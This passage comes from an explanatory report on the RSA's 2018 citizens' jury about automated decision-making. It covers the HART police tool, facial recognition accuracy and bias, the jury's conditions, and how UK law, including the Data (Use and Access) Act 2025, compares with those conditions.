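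Fair Trials also described the 53.8% accuracy as no better than flipping a coin. That is unfair, because HART chose between three categories and random guessing would be right only a third of the time. Fair Trials complained more convincingly that it was unclear whether the police ever told people about the forecasts, which was the first thing jurors wanted them to do. It also complained that Durham had not released figures on how many people joined Checkpoint, or faced prosecution, after an assessment. Without those figures, outsiders cannot tell how much difference HART made.

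### Facial recognition

Jurors were slightly more open to HART than to police facial recognition. The RSA suggests this may be because they saw HART as preventing crime rather than punishing it. In live facial recognition, cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and software compares each face with a watchlist of people the police want to find. If it detects a likely match, it alerts officers, who decide whether to stop the person.

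The jurors worried most that the police were institutionally racist and would use the technology in a racist way. They recognised that it might reduce biased stops and searches, but thought it more likely to make prejudice worse. They also asked why the police should scan people who had done nothing wrong. One juror said, "It's not the system that's biased, it's the people operating the system," and brought up the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition cameras at Notting Hill Carnival, a celebration of Caribbean culture in London.

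The cameras were also performing badly at the time. The RSA wrote that South Wales Police's system "mistakenly identified innocent people as suspects 91 percent of the time", a figure from the campaign group Big Brother Watch. This means that 91% of the system's alerts were wrong, not that it flagged 91% of the innocent people who walked past. It produced more than 2,400 false alerts over 15 deployments.

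The two percentages can differ greatly. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on the watchlist. The software spots 18 of them and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others, or about 100 people. About 85% of the 118 alerts are then wrong, even though 99.9% of people not on the watchlist triggered no alert. An officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the first percentage, while a passer-by wondering about the chance of a wrongful stop needs the second and some idea of whether that chance is the same for everyone.

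### The two workshops

That last question mattered most in the RSA's two separate workshops for young people from ethnic minorities. They were especially likely to be affected by the technology, and in the workshops they could talk among peers. The first was with students at Goldsmiths, University of London, in November 2018, and the second was at Hackney Community College in February 2019. Over 20 people took part, most of them men.

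Each workshop lasted two to two and a half hours and included a session on people's rights during a stop and search. Adam Elliott-Cooper, who had worked with community groups that monitor the misuse of police power, helped design the workshops. His background probably made it easier for participants to speak openly, though it may also have encouraged criticism of the police.

Participants accepted that the police are there to keep people safe, but most of their own encounters had been bad. They felt officers stereotyped them, and one said they were stopped more even in places with "no knife or gang crime". They disagreed about whether facial recognition would help. Several thought the police shouldn't use it unless it was perfect. One participant said 70% accuracy is easy to accept for people who are "never at risk of being stopped and searched". A couple of others thought a fully accurate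 system might be fairer because it would screen everyone the same way. One of them argued that "AI doesn't have feelings, and discrimination is led by feelings."

Others replied that accuracy would not be enough, because "it matters who is on the database to begin with". WIRED UK reported that South Wales Police was comparing faces with 500,000 custody images, which are photographs of people the police have arrested. If officers have arrested more people from one group than its behaviour justifies, that group will be over-represented among the images. The system can then send officers disproportionately to that group even if it scans everybody equally and matches every face correctly. Before the workshops took place, the jurors had also distrusted the institution more than the software.

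### Facial recognition in 2026

Police use of facial recognition has grown a great deal since then. The Metropolitan Police ran a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, using cameras on lampposts and similar structures. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people passed the cameras and that police made 173 arrests, or about one for every 2,700 passers-by. The force planned to install such cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

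These numbers don't include false alerts, so they can't show whether the technology has become more accurate. The 91% figure doesn't show current accuracy either, because it describes software in use almost a decade ago. Campaigners opposing the expansion cited the case of a man whom the police wrongly arrested after a mistaken facial recognition match.

The workshop participants who saw some promise in facial recognition liked the idea of a camera that screens everyone, because they hoped it would remove officers' discretion. Handheld facial recognition brings that discretion back, since an officer picks whom to scan. Big Brother Watch (2026) reports that 100 Metropolitan Police officers were trialling handheld devices in November 2026, and objects that these let officers scan people's faces without their consent.

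The law still lags behind police use of facial recognition. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because its policy left officers too much discretion over who to put on a watchlist. Police forces kept using the technology under general laws, and critics quoted in Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) accused them of "rushing ahead" without regulation.

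On 4 November 2026 the government promised new safeguards and an independent watchdog, as set out in the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the rules for England and Wales would form part of a Police Reform Bill. The commissioner who oversees police use of biometrics and surveillance cameras supported the plan but said lawmakers still had to define the safeguards.

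## What conditions did the jury set, and what has become of them?

The jurors answered their question with a list of conditions, which the RSA printed in two versions. The longer one covers two pages of the 2019 report. The shorter one has seven points and appears twice, in the executive summary and as a chart headed "A toolkit for institutions and citizens". Both are arranged in order from the design of an automated decision system (ADS) to its creation and then its use.

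| Stage | In both versions | Only in the longer version |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Unbiased training data; no more data than the use requires; anonymised data | The system only predicts, and a human makes the decision; each prediction comes with a stated accuracy; protection against hacking |
| Creation | Law and policy that fix who must test, monitor and audit the system; independent outside audits | Back-up systems in case of malfunction or poor use; audit standards from a body in each sector |
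| Use | A legal requirement to explain decisions; a right of appeal; safeguards in proportion to the possible harm | Clear public information about when and how an organisation uses an ADS; training and monitoring of staff, including in ethics; policies to protect against unemployment |

An organisation could follow all seven points of the short version and still let a computer reject people without involving a human or telling them. The RSA does mention human oversight in the text around both copies of the summary, and its press release said the public wanted a human in the loop. But the RSA doesn't explain why the condition is missing from the list that organisations were most likely to use.

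The two versions also differ in wording. In the longer version, the law must require an explanation of specific decisions, but the summary includes this only as an example of how to "ensure accountability". The summary is stricter on anonymity because it applies anonymisation to data in general, whereas the jurors, who were thinking mostly of NHS records, wanted organisations to *share* only anonymised data.

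Neither version includes a right to opt out, although several jurors had asked for more control over whether an ADS was used on them. One expert had told them that private companies need not serve a customer who opts out, and another said that machines make too many decisions for anyone to opt out entirely. The RSA left the question for a future jury. Its press release also warned against introducing AI "solely as a means to cut costs", which was not one of the jurors' conditions.

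### Where the conditions conflict

To check whether its software marks down older women, an employer needs each applicant's age, sex and result. It can remove the names, but if only three women over 60 applied, anyone who knows them could probably identify them. Merging them into a larger age group would protect them but might hide the bias. The longer version makes this easier to solve, because the employer could keep the full records and let an outside auditor examine them on site.

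The limit on collecting data causes a similar problem. An employer doesn't need to know applicants' ethnicity to shortlist them, but does need to know it to check that it isn't discriminating. The sensible reading is that checking for bias counts as a legitimate use of data, but neither version of the list makes this clear.

"Unbiased" is harder to pin down. The jurors were mainly worried about data with too few examples from minority groups, which would make a system less accurate for them. More examples can fix that. They can't fix records that faithfully describe unfair treatment, such as arrests in an area that the police patrol too heavily. And even with perfect records, people can disagree about whether the results are fair. Here is an invented example with 100 arrested people in each of two districts:

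| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| People the tool labels high risk | 50 | 20 |
| Of those, people who reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| People wrongly labelled high risk | 10 | 4 |

In both districts, 80% of the people labelled high-risk reoffend, and the tool identifies 80% of all those who reoffend. But it wrongly labels 20% of the people who don't reoffend in District A (10 of 50) and only 5% in District B (4 of 80), so someone who doesn't reoffend is four times as likely to get the label in District A. When reoffending rates differ between the districts, no tool that ever labels someone wrongly can be equal on all three measures, so somebody has to choose which one matters most.

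Balaram and colleagues had said that public dialogue should settle the choice between "different notions of fairness", but the jury did not make that choice in its list of conditions. The jurors did raise a related problem when they asked the experts what to do if left-handed people turned out to default on loans more often, so that the data were accurate but using them felt wrong. They and the workshop participants also stressed that checking the data is only one step, and that someone must look at how a system affects different groups.

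The weakness of keeping a human in the loop is that the person may simply agree with the computer. The jurors listed this among the disadvantages of ADS, along with the loss of skill in people who stop making decisions themselves. One remembered that when calculators were new, "we would add it up again to check that the calculator was right." People rarely do that now, and rarely need to. The jurors' remedy was to train staff, tell them how accurate the predictions are, and give them the freedom to weigh other factors. These precautions are reasonable, but they don't give staff more time to check the predictions. Careful checking also takes away some of the speed and labour savings that the jurors had listed among the advantages of ADS.

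### The gap in the law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018, between the jury's opening weekend and its June session. The jurors learned that the GDPR's right to an explanation applied only to decisions that were solely automated, meaning made without meaningful human involvement. It would cover a care insurance price set by a computer alone, but not a diagnosis a doctor made with a computer's advice, or many of the other systems the jury discussed.

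If HART only supported a human's decision, as the witnesses assured the jury, the person affected had fewer rights.

Parliament has since rewritten the British version of these rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. As Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, explains, organisations that make significant decisions by solely automated means have had to provide specific safeguards since 5 February 2026. The person affected has a right to:

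- receive information about the decision
- make representations about it
- obtain human intervention
- contest the decision.

A decision is significant if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Police forces come under parallel rules for law enforcement, which cover only decisions with adverse effects.

The Act also puts the phrase "meaningful human involvement" into the law. The ICO asks whether a person can really influence the decision before it takes effect, and has the authority, discretion and competence to change it. Applying the computer's result without considering whether it is right does not count. Helping to design the system does not count either, because that happens before anyone applies for a job or a loan.

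This is a good answer to the juror who thought people would be too lazy to disagree with a computer, since a lazy check no longer exempts an organisation from its duties. (The ICO had long interpreted the old law in the same way.) But advisory tools with a real human check still fall outside the safeguards even if they strongly influence the result, which is the gap the jurors found in 2018.

The Act also makes full automation easier. The old law generally prohibited significant decisions by computer alone. According to the employment law firm Littler, the restriction now applies only to decisions that use special category data, such as a person's health or ethnicity. The ICO, quoted on the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes this as a change from "a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". The jurors wanted a human to make the decision, but the law now mostly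 lets a computer make it and allows the person to ask for a human afterwards, which helps only those who know about the right and have the energy to use it.

For public bodies, an older rule may fill part of the gap. In a 1976 case about grammar schools in Tameside, the House of Lords held that a minister must take reasonable steps to obtain the information a decision requires. Huq argues that an official who relies heavily on an AI recommendation should therefore look into whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as into the facts of the case. Under this argument, which is not settled law, Durham would have needed to know how often HART was wrong, and about whom. The courts intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, and the duty doesn't bind private employers.

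Some details are still unsettled. The ICO consulted on draft guidance until 29 May 2026, but in mid-November its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is also in preparation. *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the ICO was still gathering material for the code in November.

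### Eight hundred rejections in an hour

A hypothetical case shows how far the law and the jurors' conditions overlap. A thousand people apply for jobs at a large company. Software scores their answers and marks 800 applicants for rejection. A recruiter spends about five seconds on each of the 800 and approves every rejection. The company's privacy notice mentions "automated tools". The software's maker tested it for bias before selling it. The rejection email gives no reasons and comes from an address that doesn't accept replies.

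The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) sets out three questions: whether a system is making a decision about a person, whether the decision is significant, and whether it is solely automated. For these rejections, the answer to the first two is yes. The law doesn't set a minimum time for human review, but nobody can weigh up an application in five seconds, so the ICO would almost certainly treat the rejections as solely automated. The table assumes that the software uses no special category data.

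| Condition | Has the company met it? | Does the law require it? |
|---|---|---|
| A human makes the decision | Only on paper | No, if the company provides the safeguards |
| Applicants know about the ADS | Barely | Yes |
| An explanation | No | Yes to information about the decision, but how much is less clear |
| A right of appeal | No | Yes, including human intervention |
| Unbiased data | Unknown | Discrimination law applies, but sets no test for training data |
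| An independent outside audit | No | No |
| Trained staff | Unknown | Not as a separate safeguard |
| Protection against job losses | No | No |

Beyond the minimum safeguards, the ICO expects employers to test regularly for biased results. It also suggests that they ask the software's maker about its own tests and consider monthly reviews. This would partly provide the audits jurors wanted, but employers would be checking themselves.

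Suppose the recruiter spends two minutes on each of the 800 applicants, nearly 27 hours in total, reading the answers and CV and sometimes overruling the software. Because a human now decides, the company meets one of the jurors' conditions but no longer has to provide the special safeguards. It still has general duties under data protection and discrimination law, but a rejected applicant loses the specific right to contest the decision. The jurors wanted both a human decision and a right to appeal, but the law requires an employer to provide only one of them.

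The five-second version takes one hour instead of twenty-seven, which also explains why so many employers end up with it. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% said they automated rejections entirely. The ICO accepts that employers may automate rejections if they do so openly and with the safeguards. If they claim that a human decides, that has to be true for every candidate, including those with low scores.

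### Who took up the conditions?

Before the jury met, the RSA said that institutions typically reply to a jury's conclusions "directly and publicly". It planned to bring the jurors back in autumn 2018 to hear what important organisations thought. The jury met again that October, but the RSA's 2019 report doesn't record a formal commitment by any institution. The report also warns that a dialogue can damage public trust if nobody acknowledges or acts on the results.

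DeepMind, which had paid for the jury, was the most obvious organisation to reply. The RSA wrote that the company had published a blog post about its involvement, but gave only the address of the blog as a whole, and no such post seems to be available now. In autumn 2018 DeepMind also ran three half-day roundtables with Involve, a public participation charity, on engaging people about AI, especially automated decisions in public services. The report of those roundtables links to the RSA's first report, but it can't be a response to the conditions because it came out in March 2019, seven months before the RSA published them.

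The RSA turned the conditions into a toolkit, which it hadn't originally planned. Asheem Singh, who ran its technology programme, wrote that he was struck by how the jurors' opinions "came together" to form a toolkit. The toolkit consists of the seven-point list and 16 questions for the public to ask, such as "Who's profiting?", and the rest of the report gives advice on running a deliberation. The toolkit is more useful for starting a conversation than for checking a system. For example, it lists unbiased training data as a condition but gives no way to test for bias. No organisation appears to have announced that it adopted the toolkit.

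The clearest follow-up was in healthcare, where the RSA worked with NHSX, then the health service's digital technology unit, on a study of how the NHS buys AI. According to *Patient AI* (Singh, 2019), the jury inspired the study. In June and July 2019 the RSA interviewed 12 people who developed, bought or used such technology. It then recommended gradual adoption, better evidence (including a rigorous test for bias) and a network of clinicians to champion AI.

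Some of this matches the jurors' conditions, particularly the test for bias and continuing training for staff, but the recommendations came from the interviews with professionals. The RSA had advertised the project as being about how the NHS could meet the citizens' conditions, yet the main chapters of *Patient AI* never go through them. One interviewee, a senior doctor, said a patient had asked whether patients have a right to know if a radiologist overrules the AI, which the conditions don't answer either.

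The RSA's *Artificial intelligence in the NHS* (2019) also used the jury to argue for going ahead, citing it as evidence of public support under certain conditions and concluding, "There is a mandate for innovation." That is a strong conclusion to draw from fewer than 30 people, especially as opponents of automated decisions in healthcare outnumbered supporters by more than two to one in the RSA's own poll.

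Others have used the project more for its methods than for the jury's conditions. The ICO's two juries drew on the RSA's poll, and academics have cited the RSA's admission about top-down questions.

The safeguards now in British law resemble the jury's conditions, since they include information, human intervention and a way to contest a decision, but they probably didn't come from the jury. The EU had already put the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest a decision into the GDPR in 2016, two years before the jury met. If either influenced the other, the GDPR probably influenced the jury, because experts explained it to the jurors before they settled on their conditions.
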